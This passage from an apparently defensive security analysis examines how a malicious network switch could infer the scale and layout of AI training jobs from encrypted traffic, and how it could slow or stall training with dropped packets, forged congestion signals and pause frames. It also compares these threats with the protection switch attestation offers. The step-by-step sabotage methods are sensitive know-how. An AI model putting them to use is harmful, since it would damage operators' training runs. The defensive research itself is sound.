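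1. It groups all cards that have exchanged traffic, directly or through others. In the example above, this gives eight groups of 256 cards, because the accelerators in a server communicate only over NVLink.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. The eight groups become one job with 2,048 accelerators.
3. For each pair of cards, it looks for long gaps between flows and uses them to divide the traffic into training steps.
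4. If all the flows in a typical step have the same size, it classifies the pair as pipeline parallelism. If the sizes vary, it classifies the pair as data parallelism.
5. It corrects mistakes by following chains. If A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then all three belong to the same data-parallel group.

From one minute of records, the system found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the jobs' owners. They also tested the classification on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. With one minute of records, it was right for 96% of pairs before the final correction and for 100% after it. For another job of the same size, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's measurements by at most 0.3%.

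Jiang and colleagues did not test encrypted traffic. Encryption leaves every item in their flow records visible, but it hides the connection numbers that a switch might use to separate one flow from the next. An observer would have to rely on pauses and the short packet that often ends a message. The grouping in the first two steps would work as before, but the classification might become less accurate.

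The bigger obstacle for an attacker is limited coverage. The provider collects records from many switches and knows how the cluster is wired, whereas a single malicious leaf switch can observe only the traffic of the cards attached to it. But a backdoor in every switch from one vendor could collect nearly as much as the provider does, and flow records are small, which makes them much easier to smuggle out than weights.

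*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) needed even less data. The system, used at Alibaba Cloud, infers a job's layout from the throughput of each network card, measured once per second. Cards in the same position in different replicas send bursts in the same rhythm, so the system converts each card's throughput into a frequency pattern and groups cards with similar patterns. The size of the groups gives the number of replicas, and dividing the total number of cards by that number gives the number of accelerators per replica. Small time shifts between bursts reveal the order of the pipeline stages.

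Alibaba takes these measurements at the servers, but a leaf switch can count the same bytes on the port to each card. Liu and colleagues report 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall for detecting network failures, but their evidence that the system infers the layout correctly is indirect. Using the inferred layout to choose which connections to test cut the number of tests by more than 95% while still catching nearly all failures. Liu and colleagues warn that the inference may fail for users who are debugging or using new forms of parallelism.

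Other fault detectors depend on how little the traffic changes from step to step. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 32 leaf and 16 spine switches in which the leaf switches count the bytes arriving from each spine during an all-reduce. The totals were so regular that a fault affecting 1% of a link's traffic stood out. FlowPulse needs the training software to label the packets of the all-reduce, and an attacker could not expect that help. *SpraySense* (2026) describes a similar detector that needs little help from the software. In a network with 64 spine switches, it needed no more than one training step of Llama-3 70B to find a link that was losing 1.5% of its packets. If switches can detect changes this small, they can also measure the volume of a training step with similar precision.

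### Estimating the size of the model

Data-parallel traffic is proportional to the size of the model, as *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of how to place training jobs in shared clusters, points out. An observer can therefore work backwards from traffic to size. For N replicas of a model with P parameters and b bytes per gradient, the formula for a ring all-reduce gives the traffic of each replica as

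V = 2(N − 1)/N × P × b

For 70 billion parameters, 2-byte gradients and 64 replicas, V is 275.6 gigabytes per step. The 32 cards of each replica share this traffic, so each sends 8.6 gigabytes, or about 2.1 million packets with 4,096 bytes of payload. Sending them at full speed takes 0.086 seconds.

An observer who counts these packets and has worked out the layout can solve for P:

P = V × N / (2(N − 1) × b)

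This gives 70 billion. But the observer has to guess b, and how the training software uses the network. The table gives the estimates of someone who assumes a plain all-reduce with 2-byte gradients:

| What the operator actually does | Traffic per replica and step | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain all-reduce, 2-byte gradients | 275.6 GB | 70 billion |
| Plain all-reduce, 4-byte gradients | 551.3 GB | 140 billion |
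| Compresses gradients to 1 byte | 137.8 GB | 35 billion |
| Shards the weights and fetches them twice per step | 413.4 GB | 105 billion |

The last row is a common form of fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator discards the weights it fetched for the forward pass and fetches them again for the backward pass. *MonkeyTree* treats sharded and ordinary data parallelism as producing the same volume of traffic, which is right only if the accelerators keep the weights between the two passes.

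An observer could probably recognise sharding, because fetching weights spreads traffic over the whole step instead of concentrating it at the end. Software that shards a model tends to fetch one layer at a time, so the number of bursts may reveal the number of layers. Precision is harder to determine from traffic, though only a few number formats are in common use.

Other choices can invalidate the estimate. Some compression methods send only the largest gradients, so the volume depends mainly on the compression setting. If several replicas share a scale-up network, they can first sum their gradients over NVLink, and that traffic doesn't pass through the scale-out switches. Mixture-of-experts models often all-reduce their experts' gradients in smaller groups than the rest of the model, so no single value of N fits. An observer should therefore expect the right order of magnitude, and a figure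 within about a factor of two when the operator uses standard settings.

Transfer speed adds little to what a switch can learn. *NIXT* (2026) describes a tool for monitoring NVIDIA's communication library and reports that a few combinations of message size and layout account for most collective traffic in a pre-training run. For a given combination, bandwidth barely depends on which model produced the traffic.

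### Whether mixture-of-experts traffic reveals the data

A plain all-reduce sends the same number of bytes whatever the gradients are, so its volume contains no information about their values. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, a small network called a router chooses experts for each token, and the all-to-all volume sent to each accelerator depends on how many tokens the router assigns to the experts there. The training data can therefore affect the traffic.

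In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token sequences from the model's expert selections alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts each, four of which process each token. Their attack needs the experts chosen for every token in all 24 layers.

A switch in a training cluster gets far less detail, because the accelerators combine thousands of tokens in each all-to-all. Suppose an accelerator sends 4,096 tokens through a model with the same numbers of layers and experts. At best, the switch gets 32 totals per layer, which add up to 16,384. The number of possible sets of totals is

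(16,384 + 31)! / (16,384! × 31!) ≈ 2³²¹

The totals therefore contain at most 321 bits per layer, or about 7,700 bits over 24 layers, which is 1.9 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the individual choices contain up to 206 bits per token. The totals are too coarse to recover whole texts this way, but the margin shrinks with smaller batches, so a service that generates text for a few users at a time could expose much more than a training run.

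Totals can still reveal what kind of data the model is processing. Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, studied a genome model whose experts run on rented servers. From the number of tokens sent to each expert, they identified the source organism among 16 candidates with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. When they padded every expert's share to match the largest in its layer, accuracy fell to 8.9%, and processing took 1.2 times as long.

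They ran inference on sequences from one organism at a time, while training batches usually mix many sources. Results for language models are also inconsistent. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) summarises earlier findings that experts in one model, Mixtral, specialise little by subject, while those in another, OLMoE, do so more clearly. An observer might notice when a training run switches from web text to code, but these experiments don't test that. Many training methods also push the router to use experts evenly, and some send a fixed number of slots to each expert, so an observer learns nothing about the data from the volume.

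*MoEcho* (2025) recovers the load on each expert from traces that the computation leaves in a server's caches. The attack requires running code on that server, so a malicious switch can't do it.

### Experiments on federated learning and language-model services

In federated learning, separate devices train a shared model and exchange updates with a central server. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic at the access point, which is in much the same position as a switch. Their classifier used a few minutes of packet sizes and timings to distinguish convolutional networks (mostly for images) from recurrent networks (for sequences). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over 98% when all the traffic came from known model families and up to 91% when some could come from unknown families.

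In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) extended the method to 5G and added transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They used only the base station's unencrypted scheduling messages and reached an average F1 score of 0.930 across the model families. They note that traffic volume alone is ambiguous when two models have similar numbers of parameters, so the classifier also needs the timing of the rounds.

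Both experiments used three client devices and small models. Updates to ResNet18, one of the models in FLARE, are less than 50 megabytes, about 3,000 times smaller than the 140 gigabytes of gradients in the example. A cluster would be easier to analyse in one respect, since its machines are identical and its network is much steadier than Wi-Fi. But an observer can usually assume that a large cluster is training a transformer, so the interesting differences are between variants of the same architecture, which neither experiment tried to distinguish.

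Research on language-model services is less directly relevant to training. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six categories the prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy. The classifier only had to distinguish between models in its training data, all of which ran on the researchers' own server. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested 28 commercial models and inferred from packet sizes and timings whether a user was asking about a sensitive topic.

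These attacks exploit the way services send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. A training run doesn't stream replies to users, so the attacks' accuracy figures don't apply to it. The figures do matter to an operator who trains models and serves customers on the same network.

### Who would mind

Traffic analysis can expose the number of accelerators, the layout, the step time, the approximate size of the model and some of its architecture. It can also expose the history of the run, including every pause and restart. Weights, gradients and the text of the training data stay hidden, provided the software doesn't make traffic volume depend on them.

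Leaking this information does little harm to a company that publishes the size of its models or trains small ones on public data, but if a company keeps these facts secret, the leak would give a competitor or foreign government a good estimate of how much computing power it is using and when the run is likely to finish. Jiang and colleagues write that cloud tenants also conceal their machine counts and parallelism strategies for privacy reasons, which is why the provider had to infer them. Timing information also helps a malicious switch choose when to delay packets to slow the job most.

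The fifth premise is therefore reasonable if the operator promises only to keep weights, gradients and data secret, though there is some doubt about mixture-of-experts models. If the operator also promises to hide the scale or design of a training run, the premise is false unless the endpoints disguise their traffic.

### What disguising the traffic costs

Padding every packet to full length adds fairly little traffic, because most gradient packets are already full. If a card sends one small packet for every 16 full ones, padding the small ones increases traffic by about 6%. Padding hides where messages end, but an observer can still count packets and estimate the size of the model.

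To hide the model's size, the endpoints can also send dummy packets until the volume reaches a round number. In the example, each card could send 16 gigabytes per step instead of 8.6. An observer who knew that the operator rounds up to powers of two could conclude only that the model has between 65 and 130 billion parameters. The all-reduce would take 0.16 seconds instead of 0.086, which would make a five-second step 1.5% longer if none of the communication overlaps with computation. The observer could still see the layout and step time.

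Hiding the step time requires sending at a constant rate, whether or not there is anything to send. RFC 9347, an IETF standard from 2023, specifies how to do this with IPsec tunnels, under the name IP Traffic Flow Security. The sender splits or combines the original packets to fit into outer packets of one fixed size, pads any remaining space, and sends the outer packets at regular intervals. The standard also allows the rate to fall when the network is congested.

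Constant rates suit steady traffic, but training sends gradients in short bursts. The table shows the method applied to the example, assuming each card sends only to its neighbour in the ring and the all-reduce can't overlap with computation.

| Constant rate per card | Time for the all-reduce | Step time | Traffic compared with the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 0.09 s | 5.00 s | 58 times |
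| 400 Gb/s | 0.17 s | 5.09 s | 30 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.69 s | 5.60 s | 8.1 times |
| 25 Gb/s | 2.76 s | 7.67 s | 2.8 times |

A cluster with its own network may have spare capacity for dummy traffic, because the operator has to build the network to handle bursts anyway. The dummy traffic would still use more power and leave no room for other jobs. Fully sharded training spreads its traffic more evenly, so it would need less dummy traffic.

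Pacer, a research system for cloud servers, sends packets on a schedule rather than at a constant rate. The schedule depends only on information the operator is willing to reveal, and Pacer inserts dummy packets when the server has nothing to send. A training cluster could use a schedule with one large burst per step, which would hide the exact volume of traffic but not the timing of the steps. However, Pacer enforces its schedule in the hypervisor, which RDMA traffic bypasses, so the network card would have to enforce it instead.

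None of these methods hides which cards communicate. To hide this, each card in the example would have to send equal amounts to all 2,047 others. Its ring neighbour would then receive only 0.39 gigabits per second from it, and the all-reduce would take about three minutes. The cards could instead relay each packet through a randomly chosen third card, so that real data could use about half the full bandwidth. But they would have to send dummy traffic to one another constantly at full speed, and every relay would add delay. Few operators are likely to accept this just to hide a job's layout from their own switches.

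## How a switch can still disrupt training

Encryption stops a switch from reading or forging content, but the switch can still delay or drop packets. The sixth premise of the argument for unverified switches is that neither action breaks the intended guarantee.

With authenticated encryption, tampering has the same effect as packet loss, because the receiver rejects each altered packet and the sender has to transmit it again. The table shows what the endpoints detect for each kind of interference when they use Ultra Ethernet's reliable delivery with its security layer, TSS, enabled.

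| What the switch does | What the endpoints find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a packet | A wrong check value | The sender transmits it again |
| Drops a packet | A missing sequence number, or no acknowledgement | The sender transmits it again |
| Sends a packet to the wrong card | The same, because the wrong card rejects it | The sender transmits it again |
| Delays a packet | A longer round trip | The collective waits |
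| Changes the order | Sequence numbers out of order | Nothing with unordered delivery; repeated transmission with ordered delivery |
| Replays an old packet | A sequence number the receiver has already accepted | The receiver ignores the data |
| Sets a false congestion mark | Nothing wrong | The sender may slow down |
| Trims a packet | A notice that the packet was cut short | The sender transmits it again |

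The endpoints notice most of this disruption, but they usually can't tell whether the cause is an attack, a fault or ordinary congestion. Altered packets are an exception, since few accidental errors get past the checksums on each cable. Very old sequence numbers are also suspicious, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium has network cards count packets whose sequence numbers fall outside the expected range, as a sign of a possible attack. An attacker who controls a switch and wants to stay hidden would therefore drop or delay packets instead of altering or replaying them.

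### What a lost packet costs

The damage depends mainly on how much the sender has to repeat. Many RoCE cards resend everything that followed the lost packet. Suppose a card sends W packets in the time it takes to learn of a loss, and the switch drops a fraction p of all packets. The share of the link's capacity that still carries new data is then

(1 − p) / (1 − p + pW)

An 800-gigabit-per-second network card sends about 244 4-kilobyte packets in a 10-microsecond round trip. If a switch drops a fraction p of the packets, a card that resends only the missing ones keeps a fraction 1 − p of its throughput.

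| Packets dropped | Repeating everything after the loss | Repeating only the lost packet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 99% |

Older network cards handled packet loss much worse. In *RDMA over Commodity Ethernet at Scale*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2016) configured a switch to drop one packet in 256 while two servers exchanged 4-megabyte messages. The cards restarted the whole message after each loss, so no message finished even though the link stayed fully busy.

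The last packet of a transfer is the most damaging to drop, because no later packet reveals the gap and the sender must wait for a timer to expire. RoCE takes its timer from InfiniBand, where the wait is 4.096 microseconds × 2ᵗ for a setting t. This is 67 milliseconds with t = 14 and just over a second with t = 18, far longer than most collectives take. A switch can identify the last packet by its length if it is shorter than the others, unless the endpoints pad their packets.

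Ultra Ethernet's timers can be much shorter. In the consortium's example, the sender waits 30 microseconds and doubles the wait after each failure, so n consecutive failures take 30 × (2ⁿ − 1) microseconds, or about 31 milliseconds for ten. When the number of failures passes a configured limit, the card reports that delivery has failed, which would probably stop the training job.

A switch can disrupt training by dropping every copy of the same packet. A spine switch will seldom receive all the copies if the sender spreads packets over many routes, but the leaf switch next to a network card can. Encryption hides the sequence number, so a switch can't normally recognise a repeated packet. However, Ultra Ethernet has an optional service class that labels repeated packets so that switches drop them less often. A malicious switch could use that label to find and drop the copies.

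### Why one slow link delays every accelerator

In synchronous training, no accelerator can start the next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived. A delay on one link therefore holds up the whole cluster.

Take the earlier example of 2,048 network cards in 32 rings of 64, with a step time of five seconds. Each card sends 8.6 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes 0.086 seconds at 800 gigabits per second. Now suppose a leaf switch runs one card's link at half speed:

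1. Every block of gradients has to pass through that card on its way around the ring, so the whole ring slows to half speed.
2. The all-reduce in this ring takes 0.172 seconds instead of 0.086.
3. The other 31 rings finish on time, but their accelerators wait for the slow ring before the next step.
4. If none of the all-reduce overlaps with computation, the step takes 5.086 seconds, which is 1.7% longer.

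The switch has removed 1/4,096 of the cards' total bandwidth, but the cluster has lost about 70 times that fraction of its speed. Over a planned 100 days, the delay is about 41 hours, or 85,000 accelerator-hours. The loss is modest because the job spends little time exchanging gradients. To double the step time, the switch would have to slow the link to about 13.5 gigabits per second, a sixtieth of its normal speed. A job whose accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for the network would slow down more. If the slow link delays all of those transfers, halving its speed makes each step 20% longer.

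The delay doesn't have to affect the same card each time. If each of 2,048 cards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious delay in a given step, the chance that at least one of them is late is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸ = 87%

This is why *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) asks testers to report the delay of the slowest 1% and 0.1% of packets as well as the average. A switch could leave the average almost unchanged and still slow nearly every training step.

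### False congestion signals in Ultra Ethernet

No check value covers congestion marks, but Ultra Ethernet's standard congestion control limits the harm from false ones by also measuring delay. The sender keeps a window, the amount of data it may have in transit. It estimates the queueing delay by taking the measured round-trip time and subtracting the receiver's response time and the round-trip time of an idle network.

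| Congestion mark | Queueing delay | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Below target | Enlarges the window, faster when the delay is small |
| No | At or above target | Enlarges the window slowly |
| Yes | Below target | Leaves the window unchanged |
| Yes | At or above target | Shrinks the window |

A false mark alone therefore doesn't shrink the window. A switch that also holds the packet back can produce both signals. If d is the average queueing delay and t is the target, the sender multiplies its window by

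max(1 − 0.8 × (d − t)/d, 0.5)

It does this at most once per idle round trip, so no single cut removes more than half the window. But the cuts add up quickly. Suppose the idle round trip is 12 microseconds, which makes the default target 9 microseconds when packet trimming is in use. A leaf switch holds back all packets from server A to server B for 18 microseconds and marks them. Each cut then multiplies the window by

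1 − 0.8 × (18 − 9)/18 = 0.6

Five cuts reduce the window to about 8% of its original size in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. With the default settings, the sender also adds a little over one packet to the window in each period, so the window settles at around three packets. With a 30-microsecond round trip, that is about 3 gigabits per second on an 800-gigabit card.

Because the switch can read the IP addresses, it can delay traffic between one pair of servers and leave the rest alone. The sender's measurements match those a real queue would produce, and the switch's own statistics can't be trusted to show the difference because the same firmware reports them. The switch can't hide the delay by adding it from the start, since the sender begins with a configured value for the idle round-trip time and only ever lowers it.

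Measurements at the receiving card can sometimes reveal that a switch is faking a queue. When a queue builds up at the last switch, the cable from that switch to the card should be fully busy. If packets arrive marked and late while the cable is often idle, the queue is either further back in the network or does not exist. Comparing several receivers can help tell which.

A spine switch has less power than a leaf switch to slow a flow with false congestion marks. When a marked packet arrives, the receiver's acknowledgement includes the mark and the value that selected the packet's route. A sender that uses "path-aware" spraying then avoids that route for at least one round trip. If a malicious spine switch carries one route in 16, its false marks mostly drive traffic away from it. The sender stops avoiding marked routes only when a large share of all its routes, by default half, are marked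 as congested. A leaf switch can mark the packets on every route, so it can reach that threshold alone.

A switch can also interfere by trimming packets. The sender then resends the trimmed packet and normally shrinks its window by one packet. If very little data has been getting through, the sender can instead cut the window to the amount that recently arrived. Trimming does less harm than silently dropping the packet, but it also looks less suspicious. The consortium expects real losses to be fairly rare in a network that trims packets, so frequent timeouts would be a reason to investigate.

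In an optional alternative, the receiver controls the sending rate by issuing credits, and the sender may transmit only as much as its credits allow. When TSS protects the credit messages, a switch can delay or drop them but can't forge them, and congestion marks no longer affect the amount of data in transit. But the consortium recommends combining credits with the standard method, because credits alone can't manage congestion in the middle of a network that has too little capacity. An operator who builds enough capacity could use credits alone and remove this attack.

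### Slowing RDMA without touching the data

RoCE's usual congestion control, DCQCN, responds only to congestion marks, so a switch can slow a sender by marking packets without delaying them. When a marked packet arrives, the receiver sends a congestion notification back, and the sender cuts its rate quickly and recovers slowly. *NeVerMore* (2022), a study of attacks on RDMA storage, reports slowing a victim's connection by injecting forged notifications. It also notes that sRDMA, an earlier proposal for secure RDMA, did not address congestion control, and it suggests sending the notifications in protected packets.

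Encryption between network cards prevents forged congestion notifications if it covers the notifications as well as the data. A switch can still set the congestion mark in the outer IP header, which makes the receiver send a genuine notification. Encryption stops outsiders from injecting notifications, but it does little to stop a switch on the path from triggering them. *ReDMArk*, a study of InfiniBand-based RDMA, demonstrated packet injection, unauthorised memory access and denial of service. Authenticated encryption protects against the first two much better than it protects against denial of service.

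Many RoCE networks also use pause frames to avoid packet loss. When a switch's buffer for incoming packets is nearly full, it sends a pause frame to make the device at the other end of the cable stop sending. That device's buffer may then fill up too, so the pause can spread back through the network. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect pause frames, because each one crosses only a single cable. MACsec doesn't help against a malicious switch either, since the switch holds the key for that cable.

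A pause frame can stop a link for at most 65,535 units of 512 bit times, or about 42 microseconds at 800 gigabits per second. A malicious switch could keep a link stopped with about 24,000 pause frames per second, which use almost none of the link's capacity.

Published attacks with pause frames mostly start from servers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRDMA*, assumed that an attacker controlled some of the machines in the cluster. These machines sent short, simultaneous bursts to one switch port:

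1. The port's queue filled up, and the switch paused its neighbours.
2. Queues then grew on those neighbours, which marked packets from unrelated connections.
3. DCQCN cut the rates of those connections, even where they shared no link with the bursts.
4. The rates fell within microseconds but recovered slowly, so occasional bursts could keep them low.

In simulations, attackers with about 2% of the machines affected nearly all connections and reduced their performance by an average of 8% to 53%, depending on the workload and background traffic. On a real cloud cluster, the attack reduced performance on NCCL Tests, a standard benchmark for collectives, by 18% to 56%. If "performance" means throughput, a job that spends 20% of each step waiting for collectives would take about 4% to 25% longer.

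A malicious switch wouldn't need the bursts, because it can send pauses and set marks directly. Wang and colleagues' results help estimate how far the effects could spread, but they don't measure an attack by a switch. The same applies to *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), in which one tenant of a shared server flooded its network card with requests, causing the card to send up to 44,440 pause frames. Even a single connection caused more than 22,000 in RDMA's "unreliable" mode, while flooding with reads in the reliable mode caused none.

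Ultra Ethernet is designed to work without pause frames, and the consortium advises against using them in networks that may drop packets. Turning them off on every network card and switch stops this attack at the trustworthy end of each cable, but congestion then causes packet loss, which RoCE cards that resend everything handle badly. Calabria and colleagues propose testing whether Ultra Ethernet can avoid visible losses with pause frames disabled. Operators would need that result for their own equipment before relying on disabled pause frames.

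### How often networks fail without an attacker

Switches and cables interrupt large training runs even when nobody interferes with them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Network switches and cables caused 35 of them (8.4%), or about one every day and a half, while faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about four network interruptions a day.

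This is an older figure, and newer equipment may be more or less reliable. It also counts only interruptions, not links that kept working but ran slowly.

An attacker could hide sabotage among these failures. A switch that stopped the Llama 3 job once a week would have added about eight interruptions to the 35. If failures occur independently, their number would often vary by about six from one such period to the next, so eight more might go unnoticed. But if all eight involved the same switch, they would stand out, because ordinary faults are spread over many devices. An operator should keep a record of failures for each switch and cable, and replace any that fail repeatedly, even if no one finds a cause. A switch with genuine firmware can fail in the same ways, so this is worth doing even if the operator trusts every vendor.

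### Working around a bad switch

Operators can limit the damage without trusting the switches, as long as the endpoints have other routes and take their own measurements.

Spreading packets over many routes protects best against a bad spine switch. In a network with 64 spine switches, avoiding one leaves 98.4% of the capacity. If each route value always selects the same route, a sender can avoid the bad switch without help from the network by no longer using values whose packets time out. Ultra Ethernet permits this but leaves the method to each vendor.

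A leaf switch is harder to avoid, since a card with one cable connects to only one leaf switch. Ultra Ethernet supports cards with several ports, each connected to a separate network, or "plane". If a card has two ports and one of its leaf switches misbehaves, the card can send everything through the other at half its total bandwidth. In the example above, this would make the step 1.7% longer, whereas a card with one cable could lose its connection entirely.

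To find the bad switch, the operator can collect round-trip times, timeouts and retransmissions from the network cards and look for what the affected routes have in common. Calabria and colleagues list many of the relevant measurements. Some of them, such as queue lengths, come from the switches, so an operator who doesn't trust the switches has to give them less weight than data from the cards.

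Even trustworthy measurements can lead an operator to blame the wrong device. A malicious leaf switch could drop only the packets that arrive from one spine switch, making the spine appear faulty. Endpoint measurements can narrow the problem to a cable and the switches at its two ends, but the operator may have to replace both switches to be sure.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state, limit the loss when a job stops. If saving takes s seconds and the job stops every M seconds on average, a common rule for the time between checkpoints is

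√(2 × s × M)

The table assumes that saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes five minutes.

| Average time between interruptions | Time between checkpoints | Time lost to saving, repeated work and restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, as in the Llama 3 run | 14 minutes | About 10% |
| 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | About 35% |

Checkpoints therefore keep a run going under frequent attacks, though with heavy overhead. They don't help against a switch that only slows the job. If the checkpoints cross the same network, a switch could also prevent servers from saving them, so the operator should keep recent copies on local disks or send them through a second network plane.

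### Whether availability belongs in the guarantee

Confidential computing usually doesn't guarantee availability, because whoever runs the machine can always turn it off. A customer who rents servers on those terms gets secrecy and integrity, but the provider can still stop the job. The sixth premise holds for that customer.

An operator who pays for a large run may not be willing to leave availability out of its security goals. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, each day of delay costs about $98,000 with 2,048 accelerators and $4.8 million with 100,000. A rival or foreign government might also gain more from delaying the run by a month than from learning the size of the model.

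Leaving availability out of the guarantees can also weaken the others. Some training methods proceed without late workers, so a switch could keep chosen gradients out of the sum by delaying them, without altering any packets. Synchronous training avoids this by waiting for every worker, which makes it slower. A switch could also delay only encrypted packets to make encryption appear slow, and an operator under pressure might then turn it off. To prevent this, the operator should investigate such a slowdown with test data and never send real gradients unencrypted for comparison.

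An operator can often realistically guarantee that no single switch can delay the run by more than a stated amount, such as 2%, rather than that no switch can delay it at all. This may be achievable without trusting any particular switch if the network has many spine switches, two planes and network cards that quickly avoid bad routes.

The limit holds only while most switches work properly. If every switch runs firmware from the same vendor, one backdoor could disable all the routes at once. Buying the switches for the two planes from different vendors would keep half the bandwidth available in that case, provided the vendors don't share the vulnerable software.

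## What attesting switches adds when traffic is encrypted

The six premises concern traffic between legitimate endpoints. If they hold, checking a switch's firmware would add nothing to the operator's guarantees for that traffic. But operators also use switches to block traffic, for example between two customers or from the cluster to the internet, and encryption can't make a switch block a packet. The conclusion that attestation is unnecessary therefore needs a seventh premise, that no guarantee depends on a switch enforcing a rule.

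### What attestation can show about a switch

The standard method for network equipment comes from Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They work at Juniper, Cisco and the US National Security Agency. Their method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each hash that the switch takes as it starts goes into a register:

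new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Malicious software that starts later can't erase the record of what ran before it. The TPM signs the registers with a key that never leaves the chip, so the switch's operating system can't forge the report either. The expected values normally come in a list signed by the manufacturer.

The hashes in a switch's attestation reports can cover code, security settings and stored credentials. They give the operator good evidence that the switch is the device the operator ordered, and that it started known firmware with the expected settings. Operators can also use the reports to find switches with outdated software.

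A matching hash doesn't show that the software behaves correctly. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, which defines the TPM, points out that a hash means little until someone ties it to an audit of the code. Publishing every version in a public log stops an operator from secretly installing a malicious one, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the code. The chain of hashes also starts with code that nothing has measured. If an attacker changes that code, none of the later hashes are reliable.

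Attestation also cannot show that an administrator configured the switch honestly. It can confirm that the settings at startup match the intended ones, but the administrator chose those settings and could turn on port mirroring an hour later without changing any of the hashes taken at startup.

Attackers can also take over a switch after it has started. Linux can hash each program as it launches, which may reveal a new malicious file, but not code that an attacker injects into a program already running. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory out of scope, along with containers and virtual machines, which network equipment increasingly uses.

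Attestation can't guarantee availability. A switch with genuine firmware can still overheat, lose power, or drop packets because of a bug.

### Encryption and attestation against five adversaries

The table compares end-to-end encryption with switch attestation as protection for the content of training traffic.

| Adversary | Does encryption protect the content? | Does attestation detect the attack? |
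|---|---|---|
| Tap on a cable | Yes. The tap records only ciphertext. | No. The tap isn't part of a switch, so every switch reports correct hashes. |
| Altered switch firmware | Yes. The firmware has no key, and endpoints reject packets it changes. | Usually. The hash differs from the manufacturer's, unless the attacker altered the first boot code or the manufacturer's own release. |
| Hardware implant in a switch | Yes. The implant handles the same ciphertext as the switch. | Rarely. An implant can copy or change packets while leaving the firmware intact. |
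| Malicious administrator | Only if the administrator can't control the endpoints or the key service. | Partly. Unapproved firmware shows up, but misuse of genuine features may not, and the administrator may control the list of approved hashes. |
| Exploit after boot | Yes. The attacker controls the switch but not the endpoints' keys. | Rarely. The switch took most of its hashes before the attack. |

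Encryption protects content against all five threats, though against the administrator it does so only under one condition. Attestation is reliable only against altered firmware. Encryption already protects the content in that case, but attestation also lets the operator keep the switch off the network before it delays packets or records traffic patterns.

Even that benefit depends on where the attacker altered the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, that states and other attackers target networking equipment in the supply chain to install backdoors. If someone changes the firmware between the factory and the data centre, its hash no longer matches the one the manufacturer signed. If the attacker gets into the manufacturer's build system, the manufacturer signs the hash of the backdoored version and every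 switch passes. Attestation is therefore least likely to catch a backdoor that is in all of one vendor's switches and could stop a whole cluster.

Detecting implants requires physical inspection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards.

Exploits after boot are a practical concern for switch makers. In a summary of a Cisco presentation, Tech Field Day (2026) lists three attacks: gaining higher privileges in the kernel, flooding the routing software, and exploiting errors in how software programs the forwarding chip. None requires changing the firmware that the switch hashes at boot. Cisco describes defences for a running device, such as randomising its memory layout at each start and refusing to execute code hidden in incoming data.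 These defences make exploits harder, but they don't give a remote verifier evidence that no exploit has succeeded.

### Switches that operators rely on anyway

Some switches must be trusted because they hold keys. Every switch handles plaintext when MACsec encrypts each cable, and so does any switch that decrypts gradients to add them up. Other switches hold no keys, but the operator relies on them to isolate machines from each other.

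In a cluster with several tenants, encryption provides most of the separation if each tenant has its own keys. If a switch delivers one tenant's packet to another's server, the receiving card can't decrypt it. But encryption doesn't stop one tenant from flooding another's links or protect services that accept unencrypted connections.

Cisco sells Hyperfabric, a system that divides a network into zones and prevents workloads from communicating outside them. Its white paper presents this as isolation for confidential computing, which otherwise protects data from the surrounding infrastructure. A malicious switch could ignore the zones without exposing a tenant's properly encrypted data to other tenants. But if an unencrypted storage server relies on the zones for protection, the same switch could let anyone reach it.

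The management network is a clearer case. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws in servers' management controllers, including some that allow full remote access. The controllers have their own network, which encryption on the training network's cards doesn't cover. If the management network's switches let a compromised server reach other servers' controllers, the attacker may be able to take over machines where gradients are in plaintext. A failure in these switches can therefore undermine the second premise, that only trustworthy endpoints hold the keys.

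### Limiting how much data can leave

A switch can also be responsible for keeping the weights inside the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues make this a central part of their draft standard for Security Level 5, which a non-profit task force published in March 2026. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report, means protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable states' highest-priority operations. The draft places every system that uses the weights of protected models in a "weight enclave" and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

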